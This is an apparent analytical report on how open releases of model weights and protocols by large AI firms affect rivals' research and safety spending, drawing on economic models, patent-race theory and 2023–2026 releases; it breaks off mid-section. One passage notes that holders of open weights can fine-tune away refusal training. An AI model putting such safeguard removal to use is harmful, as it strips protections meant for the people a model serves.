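# How a dominant AI firm's open release changes rivals' research and safety investment

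## What counts as an open release by a dominant AI firm?

An open release is the publication of something an AI developer could have kept private or sold. Usually the developer publishes a model's trained parameters, which anyone may download, run and modify. Sometimes it publishes a protocol, a written specification of how AI programs connect to outside tools or to each other. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Amazon have all released models openly, as have much smaller companies such as the Chinese start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

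When a firm with far more money, computing power or users than its rivals makes an open release, a smaller lab has to compete with a product that is free to obtain, but it can also build on that product. Which effect is stronger, and how the lab's research and safety spending change, depends partly on what the firm released and where in the market it is strong.

### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

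A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The numbers inside those operations are the model's parameters, or weights. During training, a computer repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. The result is a large file of numbers. Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion of them. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the file fits in the memory of two high-end Apple desktop computers.

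A model's weights are expensive to produce but cheap to copy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, but anyone can download the trained model.

A base model is a general model that others adapt to make their own models or products. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a much smaller set of examples to shift its weights towards a task, a language or a manner of answering. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can train those refusals away. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, use "fine-tuning" more broadly, for any costly adaptation, including written instructions, document search and the tools that a company builds around a model. This broader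 sense also captures what a company learns about the strengths and typical failures of one family of models by working with it for a year. Some of that knowledge is useless with any other family.

### What each kind of release gives a rival

Openness is a matter of degree, as Xu and colleagues stress, but four forms cover most cases.

An open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A rival can serve the model from its own machines, fine-tune it and examine its internals. Under a permissive licence, the rival can also sell the result and keep its own changes secret. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists two such licences among the leading releases: MIT for DeepSeek's models, and Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen.

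Other developers write their own, more restrictive terms. According to Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, the licence for Muse Spark Open requires users to display "Built with Muse" and follow an acceptable-use policy. Companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model. The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so a lab cannot be sure that it may train its own model on them. The licence explicitly allows internal research. Nobody has tested it in court, and Lambert expects many users to ignore it.

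A fully open-source model, such as OLMo from the non-profit research institute Ai2, comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights. A rival can repeat the training, change one part of it and see what difference that makes, which is not possible with the weights alone. Large firms seldom release this much. Nvidia, the chip maker, publishes much of the data behind its Nemotron models but not all of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the description of training data asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. A lab that adopts one of these models cannot inspect or redo the choices made about its training data.

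Neither kind of release includes technical support or the hardware to run the model. Mozilla reports a survey of 1,411 developers in which 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a difficulty with open models, 23% the complexity of deployment and 22% the lack of specialised support. The publisher often sells this computing power and support. Alibaba charges for hosting Qwen. Amazon lets anyone download its model Ergo, but *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that the fastest version runs on Amazon's own chips, at 2,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, compared with somewhat over 400 for the company's standard service.

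Downloaded weights also lack the safeguards that a developer puts around a model it runs itself, such as input and output filters. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason and advises users to add their own guardrails, but whoever deploys the model decides whether to do so.

An open protocol is a published specification and includes no model. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, specifies how an AI application finds out what an outside program can do and how it calls that program. A common protocol lets ten applications and twenty tools connect through thirty implementations, where they could otherwise need two hundred separate connectors. A rival may implement the specification without payment and keep its own code private. It may also alter the specification, but if nobody else adopts the altered version, it won't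 connect to other products. The release gives the rival compatibility, but the rival still needs its own model, tools and customers.

A free but closed service looks much like an open release to a consumer, but a rival can do far less with it. In April 2026, Meta offered the first Muse Spark through its website and app. It was the company's first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Competitors could query the model and study its answers, but they could not copy, modify or host it. Meta could also change the price or withdraw the service at any time, whereas published weights stay in circulation whatever the publisher later decides.

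### Dominance overall and dominance in the open tier

In this report, a dominant firm is one with a large lead in money, computing power, users or standing in the layer of the market where it makes its release. The layers include chips, cloud computing, models, the protocols that connect them and the applications that reach the public. A firm can lead in one layer without leading in others. Amazon, for example, is the largest seller of cloud computing but a latecomer among the leading model developers. Anthropic had fewer users and less money than OpenAI or Google when it published its protocol, so even that case fits the definition only loosely.

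Meta, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba are large firms with businesses besides their open models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta and Google can pay for building and running models with advertising revenue, while other labs rely on subscriptions and fees for access to their models. OpenAI's other business is its closed models and the chatbot built on them.

The companies that lead in open models are mostly not the largest AI firms. DeepSeek and Moonshot have each led the open tier without being the largest firm in AI or even in China. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. In August 2026, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. DeepSeek had just overtaken Google there in number of requests. These figures cover only traffic routed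 through OpenRouter, so they are not shares of the whole market. The pattern is similar for capability. When Muse Spark Open was released, Lambert placed it behind both Moonshot's Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Alibaba is the main exception because it is both a very large firm and a leading developer of open models. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of its Qwen models.

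Much of the evidence on how rivals respond, including the market reactions to DeepSeek's R1 and to Kimi K3, therefore comes from releases by firms that were not dominant overall. It applies only indirectly to a dominant firm's release. A free model is much the same product whoever publishes it, so its effect on prices should carry over. Its effect on expectations carries over less well, because a lab deciding whether to begin several years of research also considers future free models, and a company with advertising revenue can keep releasing them for longer than a start-up that must eventually make money from its models. Nationality also complicates the comparison. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of equal size and performance, so the reaction to R1 may understate how the same model would have affected American labs if Meta had published it.

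### Releases from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Release | Developer | What became available |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | Weights, at first only for approved researchers; copies soon spread online |
| November 2024 | Model Context Protocol | Anthropic | A protocol specification |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Weights, permissive licence |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI | Weights, permissive licence |
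| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta | A free closed service |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Weights, custom licence |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Meta | Weights, custom licence |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Weights |
| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon | Weights |

Meta's record shows that rivals cannot count on a firm to keep the same release policy. The company published model weights for three years, withheld them in April 2026 and resumed publishing them six months later.

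Large firms also choose how good a model to give away. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and its closed GPT-5 two days later. The larger gpt-oss model scores about 141 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and GPT-5 scores 150. Meta announced a stronger closed family, Muse Wonder, a few days before Muse Spark Open, which Lambert takes to be a safety-tuned copy of an already superseded version of Muse Spark. But Moonshot published its flagship, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. It sold access first, though. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) recorded that the model launched as a paid service on 23 October, with the weights promised for 4 November.

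### How far open models trail closed ones

The newest measurement of how far open models trail closed ones dates from 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open model's score on an index designed for comparisons over time and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323 and trailed by 177 days. The leading closed model scored 368.

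The best open model is about three months behind, and the best from a large American firm is about six. The lag grows each day until the next open release. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out. The lag has not shrunk steadily over time. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, DeepSeek R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Epoch AI used a different index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

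These numbers probably understate the gap somewhat because, as Raschka acknowledges, they leave out closed models that labs have built but not released. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also warn against measuring the gap over time with a single fixed set of benchmarks, since every benchmark belongs to a particular era. The lag is longer in hacking and cyber defence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months in October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate of four to seven months from the UK government's AI institute.

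A smaller lab that plans around public test scores may also think a free model is closer to the frontier than it is. On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, Amazon (2026) reports 77.9% for the free Kimi K3.1 Pro and 71.3% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. On a private set of engineering tasks whose data Amazon kept out of training, Kimi scored 58.6% and Opus 85.3%. Amazon has a model to sell and picked the tasks, but its own model, Ergo, also scored about twenty points below Opus on the private set.

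### The chain from release to safety methods

An open release can affect the variety of safety methods in the field through a chain of causes:

1. A dominant firm publishes a model or a protocol.
2. The release changes what a smaller lab expects to earn from its own work. A competing base model will probably fetch less, while a product built on the free model costs less to make.
3. The lab adjusts its research. It may stop training base models, specialise in something that the free model does badly, build on the free model, or carry on as before.
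4. Its safety investment, meaning the money, staff, computing power and delay it accepts to reduce harm, changes along with its income and with the kind of model it still controls. A lab that no longer trains a base model has no training data to filter for dangerous material, for instance.
5. Across all labs, these decisions alter how many distinct safety approaches people are pursuing: refusal training, filtering of training data, separate filter models, study of a model's internals and others.

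Each step in this chain can fail even if the others hold. A free model might drive several labs out of base-model training without changing the variety of safety methods, if those labs had all relied on the same refusal training. A release can also affect that variety directly, because published weights let people outside any lab try their own safety methods, whatever happens to the smaller labs' returns.

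## Why would a profit-seeking firm give its model or protocol away?

A firm that publishes a model's weights gives up fees it could have charged and helps its competitors. Economists and the firms themselves have offered five main reasons for doing it anyway. A free model can raise sales of something else, bring in improvements from outside, establish a standard, impress researchers and investors, or hurt a competitor.

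A smaller lab can lose customers to a free model whatever the firm's reason for releasing it, but the reason affects whether the releases will continue. A firm that gives models away to sell cloud computing will keep doing so as long as the cloud business is profitable, while one that wants to hurt a competitor can stop once that competitor has left the market.

### Cheaper complements

Two products are complements when people use them together, so that a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Suppose a customer will pay at most $10 for a job that needs both a model and computing time. The seller of computing time can charge up to $6 if the model costs $4, and up to $10 if the model is free. A firm that earns little from models and a lot from computing therefore gains when models become cheap, and it may gain enough to pay for training a model to give away. Habibi (2025), in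 *Open Sourcing GPTs*, reviews the older research on open-source software and finds that this is the most common explanation for companies' releases.

The complement can also be the firm's own better model. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) compares older and lighter open models to the free tier of a paid service. Developers try the free version and pay when they need more. The paper's examples include Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and an old xAI model, Grok-1.

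A firm with this motive should open the layer where it earns little, keep the profitable layer closed, and make the free product work best with what it sells. Amazon's Ergo fits this pattern because it runs fastest on Amazon's chips. So does TensorFlow, a free library for building neural networks. Foster recounts that Google designed it to work easily with the AI chips it rents out. Meta's Muse Spark Open fits less well, because Meta's advertising business gains only indirectly when another company runs the model. Meta says that seven outside platforms offered the model on release day and that it came with optimisations for chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia.

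Share prices suggest that investors expect complementary businesses to protect a firm when a rival releases a model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) also covers the days around the launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that mainly sell models, fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which develop models alongside much larger businesses, fell 0.7% and 1.3%. Taboga does not treat the falls as effects of the release, because the same days brought company earnings, a fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Shares in recently listed companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax also tend to swing more, though the gap between the two pairs is very large.

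### Improvement from outside

Outside developers find an open model's faults, write tools for it and work out better ways to adapt it. In ordinary open-source software, they add code to the product itself. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) points out that with AI models they mostly contribute fine-tuning data, applications and patterns of use, which the publisher can draw on for its next model. A firm that wants this help should release its model early, provide good tools for adapting it and visibly use what outsiders produce.

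Jamison and Yu tried to estimate what the help is worth, using data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They found that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and concluded that firms must expect the rest from better future models. This is weak evidence that firms release models in order to improve later ones, because the study set the costs of openness to match firms' actual choices, then attributed the shortfall to expected gains from future models. A firm that hoped to gain later from a weakened competitor would show the same shortfall.

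### Control of a standard

Foster quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, giving this reason. He says that open-source software "often becomes an industry standard", which makes it easier to bring new inventions into Meta's products. The release of Muse Spark Open is consistent with that. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes two accompanying tools from the PyTorch ecosystem, Helion for running the model fast and TorchTitan for training it further. PyTorch is a machine-learning library that began at Meta. But the model also works with several unrelated tools, so developers can use it without adopting the ones Meta prefers.

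Setting a standard is a more natural motive for publishing a protocol. Writing a specification costs little compared with training a model, and the publisher can keep its own model closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which are worth more to a customer if they can use the customer's existing programs. However, publishing the protocol gives competitors' models the same ability. A publisher with this motive should want the widest possible adoption, with no fee and no limit on users, but try to keep some influence over later versions.

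The Model Context Protocol has spread to companies far larger than Anthropic was when it published the protocol. Meta, for example, now advertises its Muse Spark Open model partly by how well it works with Anthropic's standard. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that Meta's benchmark table for the model included MCP-Atlas, which tests how a model chooses among 220 tools available through the protocol. Muse Spark Open scored 89.2, the best result in the table.

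### Recruitment and reputation

An impressive release shows researchers, customers and investors what a firm can do. Moonshot may be the clearest example. Taboga writes that within days of launching Kimi K3, the company was reportedly preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion.

A firm that publishes for reputation should publish its best work and explain its methods. Moonshot released its flagship, but Meta held back Muse Wonder. Reputation explains the wording of Meta's announcement better than its choice of model. The company called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, and Riley reports that it scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of office-type tasks for agents, against 31.1 for Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Three Chinese open models beat Muse Spark Open on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1. These results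 don't measure effects on recruitment, which Habibi and Jamison and Yu also leave out of their estimates.

### Weakening rivals

A free model limits what competitors can charge for a similar one, so a firm might release one to weaken them. The best evidence of this intent would be a release that is profitable only if it hurts a competitor, for example because the firm loses more in sales than it could recover from complementary products or outside help. Another sign would be the firm ending its releases soon after a competitor gave up.

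A model's licence gives some evidence of why a firm released it. In Foster's comparison, the licence for Llama 2 and 3 let companies with fewer than 700 million users adopt the models for free, which excluded the very largest firms. It also forbade anyone to train other language models on Llama's outputs. A firm trying to weaken rivals would write such terms, but so would one that simply wanted many applications built on its technology without helping its main competitors.

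### Habibi's evidence on the release decision

The best statistical evidence on when firms release their models openly comes from Habibi, who compiled the scores of 86 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. He measured each model's lead over the best open model available at the time, then estimated how that lead related to the chance of open release.

A model with a lead 10 points larger, on a 100-point scale, was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be released. The model's absolute score made almost no difference once its lead was accounted for. OpenAI, for example, published GPT-2 but withheld GPT-3, which was far better than any open model.

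For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to publish than other organisations. But large technology firms were 21 points more likely to publish than other for-profit developers, which made them about as open as non-profits with the same lead. The 21-point estimate is uncertain, with a range of roughly 3 to 39 points, and only Google, Meta and Microsoft counted as large technology firms. The sample also predates DeepSeek R1.

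These are correlations, and several motives could produce them. Large technology firms own more complements and more applications that would benefit from outside improvements. But firms tended to withhold models that had a lead, which were the most likely to impress, and this counts against reputation as the main motive.

Habibi explains the pattern with a model of a firm that owns a share of all the applications that could use a language model. Outside companies own the rest. The firm starts with a better language model than the best open one. Each period, it can sell outsiders access or publish the model permanently. Using a model also improves it. If the firm keeps its model closed, only its own use counts:

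next quality = current quality + ψ × own computing

If the firm publishes, outsiders' use counts as well:

next quality = current quality + ψ × own computing + φ × outsiders' computing

Computing spent on applications also leads to better models. Publishing a model makes the technology improve faster, which raises profits in the firm's own applications, but it ends the income from selling access. That income grows with the firm's lead, because customers will pay little for a model that barely beats a free one. The firm therefore stays closed once its lead is large enough.

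The firm's willingness to publish rises and then falls as its share of applications grows, forming an inverted U. With a small share, the firm has few products that would benefit from faster improvement, so it prefers to sell access. With a moderate share, it gains more from outsiders' help than it loses in fees. With a very large share, it does most of the computing itself and outsiders add little.

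Habibi solved the model numerically and warns against taking the values literally, so the model does not establish the share at which the peak occurs. As a rough guide to actual shares, he looked at patent applications on language generation. Microsoft, Google and Meta each covered 11% to 13% of the technical categories in those applications, so most uses of the technology probably lie outside any one firm.

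The theory also implies that a firm can act against open rivals while keeping its own model closed. The firm should charge less than the price that would maximise its current revenue, because every customer who leaves for the open model helps to improve that model. If its lead is large, the firm would also gain from rules that slow open development.

DeepSeek and Moonshot are the main problem for the inverted U. They own few applications, so under the theory they should have kept their models closed, yet they published some of the best open models. Reputation or the difficulty of selling a closed Chinese service abroad might explain this, but neither is part of the theory.

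### The model of Xu and colleagues

Habibi's firm is either open or closed. Xu and colleagues, in a version of their paper from November 2026, let openness vary by degree and ask how much a firm should disclose when its customers may later switch to a competitor. Three companies take part:

- The **incumbent** develops a model.
- The **deployer** adapts the model and sells an application.
- The **entrant** offers a competing model in the second of two periods.

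In the first period, the incumbent chooses a high or low fee per unit of use and a level of openness, η. The deployer then decides how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the AI model. This effort costs cQ² / (1 + η), where c is a constant, so more openness makes adaptation cheaper. A lower fee also encourages effort, because the deployer keeps more of its revenue. A better-adapted application attracts more use, which the economic model sets equal to Q.

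In the second period, the deployer decides whether to stay with the incumbent or switch to the entrant. The incumbent's published tools and technical details also make the entrant's model easier to adapt, which divides the cost of adapting it by 1 + η. But the deployer has learned how the incumbent's model behaves, which divides the cost of staying by 1 + kQ, where k is how much the deployer learns about that model from each unit of use. If the two developers charge the same fee and are equally open, the deployer stays when kQ is at least η.

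The incumbent chooses among three strategies. Under *Harvest*, it charges the high fee, opens fully and lets the deployer leave. Under *Defend*, it charges the high fee but restricts openness enough to keep the deployer. Under *Dominate*, it charges the low fee, so that heavy use builds experience and the deployer stays despite greater openness.

The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its illustrative cases, in which the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and openness can reach 1.5.

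| Model-specific learning (k) | Best strategy | Fee | Openness | First-period effort | Second-period supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Entrant |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Incumbent |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Incumbent |

When learning is weak, the incumbent could keep the deployer only by disclosing very little, and it would lose more in current sales than it would gain later. Once learning reaches a k of about 0.19, keeping the deployer becomes worthwhile, and openness drops from 1.5 to about 0.3. As learning strengthens further, the incumbent can disclose slightly more. Above about 0.24, extra use ties the deployer to the model strongly enough that the incumbent cuts its fee to encourage use, and openness jumps to more than 1.1.

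The model treats the two developers' products as equally capable and, in its basic form, assumes that the entrant will appear. It also requires an incumbent that can charge a high fee for a fully open model, but under a permissive licence other companies can host the same weights and drive the price down. Taboga notes that the cost of renting chips limited what anyone could charge for running DeepSeek R1. Meta's licence offers some protection from this competition, though Riley and Lambert describe its revenue condition differently. According to Riley, a company needs a separate agreement if it sells the model as a hosted service and has taken more than $20 million over twelve months. Lambert gives the period as one month.

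### How a full-openness mandate can lower welfare

If a law required full openness, an incumbent that was already harvesting would change nothing. One that was defending would have to disclose more but would keep the same fee, so adaptation would become cheaper and welfare would rise. Xu and colleagues define welfare as all the companies' profits plus the benefit to users.

An incumbent that was dominating instead raises its fee. It charged a low fee only because heavy use would keep the deployer, and full openness now makes the deployer leave anyway. In the table's last case, openness rises slightly, from 1.41 to 1.50, while the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and first-period effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1. First-period welfare falls by 13.0, and second-period welfare rises by 8.4 because the entrant's model is now easier to adapt. Total welfare falls by about 3%, which Xu and colleagues call an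 openness trap.

With these numbers, the trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range the paper considers. Everywhere else, a mandate leaves welfare unchanged or raises it. The trap can disappear if the deployer can reuse its experience with a competing model. If a competitor must pay to enter the market, a mandate can also help by making entry worthwhile. The calculation leaves out safety benefits and the cost of compliance, so it shows how a mandate could lower welfare but gives little reason to expect that one would.

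### The open-weights letter and its signatories

In public, firms defend openness mostly as good for customers and the country. More than 200 organisations signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). They argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, increase competition and protect customers from dependence on one supplier. They accept that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, but say that wide access helps defenders find and fix weaknesses. They ask American policymakers to fund computing power and shared training resources, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

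Most of the signatories would gain from cheap models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computing power. Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten host open models. Companies such as Notion and Replit build products on models, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that do the same. Many of the signatories are therefore asking for another company's product to be free. Mozilla signed too, as did Lambert's publication, Interconnects AI, so two of the main observers of open models also advocate for them.

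Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign, but OpenAI and Google did, although they also keep their best models closed. Meta signed while its Muse Spark was closed. The signatories also defend distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, which Meta's licence for Llama 2 and 3 had prohibited. A firm gives up very little by signing, and its signature is a poor guide to what it will publish.

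### Meta's changes of policy

Meta's retreat from open weights began with Muse Spark in April 2026 and lasted only four months. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported the release of a much smaller model on 10 August. Muse Spark Open followed in October.

Habibi's inverted U cannot explain why Meta retreated from open release or why it returned, because its share of applications can hardly have changed enough in so short a time. Meta's lead over open models explains more. By October, Kimi K3 had been available for three months and Lambert ranked it above Muse Spark Open, so Meta had less to lose by publishing. It withheld Muse Wonder, which had better prospects of earning fees. The firm in Habibi's theory can also wait and publish later. It is less clear that Muse Spark's lead in April was large enough to justify closing it. The theory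 also assumes that everyone uses the best free model, so publishing a weaker one would attract no outside help. Meta's release makes sense only if some users prefer an American model or value particular strengths such as tool use.

The three strategies described by Xu and colleagues fit Meta's choices less well. Llama was open but carried no high fee, so it was not Harvest. The closed Muse Spark resembles Defend, and the return to open weights could be a move towards Dominate. But that shift would require the strength of model-specific learning to have changed substantially within a few months, and nothing suggests that it did. Meta uses its models in its own apps, which makes it both developer and deployer. Xu and colleagues find that a firm combining both roles would choose full openness, because it cannot lose itself as a customer. That matches Llama but not the decision in April 2026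 to keep Muse Spark closed. They caution that differences in capability can produce the same patterns as their strategies, which may apply here because Muse was a new family of models.

Meta's own explanations leave its motives unclear. According to Habibi, Zuckerberg expected little near-term revenue from LLaMA in 2023 and wanted to build generative AI into all of Meta's products. Those reasons still applied when Meta kept Muse Spark closed. In October 2026, Meta explained the release of Muse Spark Open by saying "we want everyone to have access to the best models", but its best model stayed closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, referred to security and performance.

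One company's reversal is weak evidence, but together with the 86 earlier models it suggests, as a working rule, that large firms sell models that are well ahead of the best open ones and publish those that no longer are. If so, a smaller lab should expect to compete with free models about as good as the best existing open model. It should also expect the timing of Meta's releases to depend partly on what Moonshot and DeepSeek publish.

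## Can a free release stop a rival from starting its own research?

A free model can stop a rival from starting a project by removing enough of the income the rival expected to earn from it. Economists call it preemption when a firm's early move makes an investment no longer worthwhile for a competitor, even if the firm didn't intend that effect.

### A training run before and after a free release

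Suppose a smaller lab is considering a training run that would cost $100 million. The run has a 60% chance of producing a model worth $250 million and otherwise produces nothing of value. On average the lab would take in 0.6 × $250 million, or $150 million, so it expects a gain of $50 million and should go ahead.

Then a large firm publishes a similar model. Customers will pay the lab only for what its model does better, so a successful model would be worth $120 million instead of $250 million. The average income drops to $72 million, so the run would lose $28 million on average and the lab should not start it.

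The lab also has an idea for a product, perhaps a program that checks insurance claims. Building it on the free model would cost $10 million. The product has the same 60% chance of success and would be worth $30 million if it succeeded, so the expected gain is $8 million. A $30 million product could not pay for a $100 million base model, so without the free release the lab could have built it only by renting another company's model and paying the fees out of the $30 million.

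In general, a free release deters investment in what it replaces and encourages investment in work that builds on it. The lab in the example still does profitable work, but it spends a tenth as much and no longer trains a base model. The $8 million may be optimistic, because every other lab can build on the same free model and some will have the same idea.

The run can still be worth starting even if the lab's customers find the free model useful. It is worth starting if success would bring in more than about $167 million, which is the cost divided by the chance of success. If a weaker free model cut the value of success to $200 million, the expected gain would still be $20 million.

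A free release is much better at preventing a training run than at halting one. If the lab has already spent $70 million when the free model appears, finishing the run costs another $30 million and brings in $72 million on average. The lab should therefore finish, even though it can expect to lose money on the run as a whole.

The smallest labs are probably the easiest to deter. In Habibi's theory, both small and large firms may profit from developing a new language model when the best open model is modest. When the best open model is very good, only larger firms are likely to profit, because they can use an improvement across more of their own applications.

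### When a dominant firm gains by keeping a rival out

The standard theory of deliberate preemption comes from Richard Gilbert and David Newbery's 1982 work on monopolists and patents. As Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) summarise it, a monopolist will patent a technology it neither uses nor licenses if the patent costs less than the profit it keeps by preventing entry.

Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million. If an entrant patents a competing technology, prices fall and each company earns $40 million. The patent is therefore worth $40 million to the entrant but $60 million to the monopolist, whose profit would fall by that much if the entrant got it. The monopolist can outbid the entrant even if the monopolist is worse at research. This is true whenever one company alone earns more than two competitors earn together.

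A rival may still train an equally good model after a free release, because published weights, unlike a patent, don't give their owner the right to exclude others. The release discourages the rival only because it would have to compete with a free model. The firm that publishes also gives up its own fees, and it can't start charging for the same model once the rival has left, because anyone can still download a copy. A free release can be a profitable way to keep rivals out only if the firm makes its money elsewhere, for instance from cloud computing or a stronger closed model.

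The theory also assumes that nobody can sell a patent after winning it. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) showed that the result no longer holds without this assumption. If companies can trade patents, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race, and one company then buys the other's patent. A large AI firm can likewise license a smaller lab's model or buy the lab, unless competition authorities object. Either may cost the firm less than giving away a model to keep the lab out.

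A further assumption is that research is predictable, so a company that is slightly ahead stays ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues examined what happens when discovery depends partly on luck in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. In their first model, a company's chance of making the discovery at any moment grows with the time it has spent on research. One company working alone would make a profit, but if two competed from the start and neither quit, both would lose money. One company starts slightly earlier than the other.

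The early company always has more experience, so it is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. After that it will never quit, and the later company can expect only losses. The later company foresees this and does not start. Even a tiny lead is enough to deter it, though it might have had almost as good a chance of making the discovery.

The outcome changes if a company that is behind can overtake the leader. This can happen when research has several stages, because the follower may finish an early stage first. It can also happen when companies hide their work, because the leader then learns of a rival's progress too late to respond. In these versions, companies that are nearly even compete hard, and one gives up only when the other is well ahead.

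AI development is closer to the patent-race models in which a follower can overtake the leader. Labs train models in several stages and usually keep a run secret until they announce the result. By the time Meta published Muse Spark Open, two Chinese labs with far less money had already released better open models. Several labs also sell comparable models, whereas a patent race has one winner. A dominant firm would probably need a large and lasting lead to keep rivals from starting their own research.

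### Publishing to make the prize smaller

Research on strategic disclosure is closer to open release, because it studies firms that give their knowledge away. Patent examiners compare each application with everything already public, called the prior art, so a company can publish its findings to narrow what anyone, including itself, can later patent. Parchomovsky, in *Publish or Perish* (2000), argued that a company losing a patent race might publish to stop its rival from getting the patent.

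Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, doubted that companies in second place would often have the chance. American law at the time favoured the first inventor. They showed, however, that a leader could gain from publishing, and gave an example with two inventors who must each pay 35 to stay in the race:

| | Patent value | Leader's chance | Leader's expected gain | Follower's chance | Follower's expected gain |
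|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 100 | 60% | 25 | 40% | 5 |
| After publication, if both continue | 70 | 55% | 3.5 | 45% | −3.5 |
| After the follower quits | 70 | 100% | 35 | – | – |

Publication raises the follower's chance of winning from 40% to 45%, but it lowers the patent's value so much that the follower is better off quitting. The leader ends up with 35 instead of 25, even though it has made the patent less valuable.

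Publication can also correct a follower's overconfidence. In another example, the follower believes it has a 60% chance of winning when its true chance is 20%. After the leader publishes, the follower's true chance rises to 30% and the patent is worth 85. The follower now sees that it would pay 35 for an expected return of 25.5, so it quits. Lichtman and colleagues chose the numbers in both examples to illustrate the mechanism, and other numbers can reverse the result.

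Releasing model weights shrinks a rival's prize, much as a patent examiner's refusal would, because someone who can download a good model will pay little for another of the same quality. But the leader's reward for driving out a follower is much less certain than in the example, where only two inventors compete and the leader is sure to win once the other quits. If Meta's releases persuaded one lab to give up, Meta would still face Moonshot, Alibaba and many others, which would gain from the lab's departure without having spent anything to cause it.

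A dominant firm can sell access to a closed model and let others test it, so it doesn't need to release open weights to discourage rivals by showing them how far behind they are. A release can also encourage rivals if it shows that the dominant firm's model is not especially good.

*Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2005) examines how publishing research can prolong a patent race. After a company publishes, an invention that would have earned a patent the day before may no longer be enough of an advance, so companies have to achieve more before anyone can win. This effect depends on patent law's minimum standard, but AI has a commercial counterpart. A lab whose unreleased model is no better than the newest free one may keep training it until it is better. A free model could thus cause one lab to cancel its research and another to spend more on it.

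### The releases of October 2026

In October 2026, Meta published an open model just as two smaller labs were about to publish theirs. One was Reflection AI, an American start-up backed by Nvidia, and the other was Mistral, a French company.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 August | Meta releases the small model Muse Glimmer and says it is preparing to open Muse Spark 1.2 |
| 5 October | Reflection unveils Beam, its first open-weight model, in early access |
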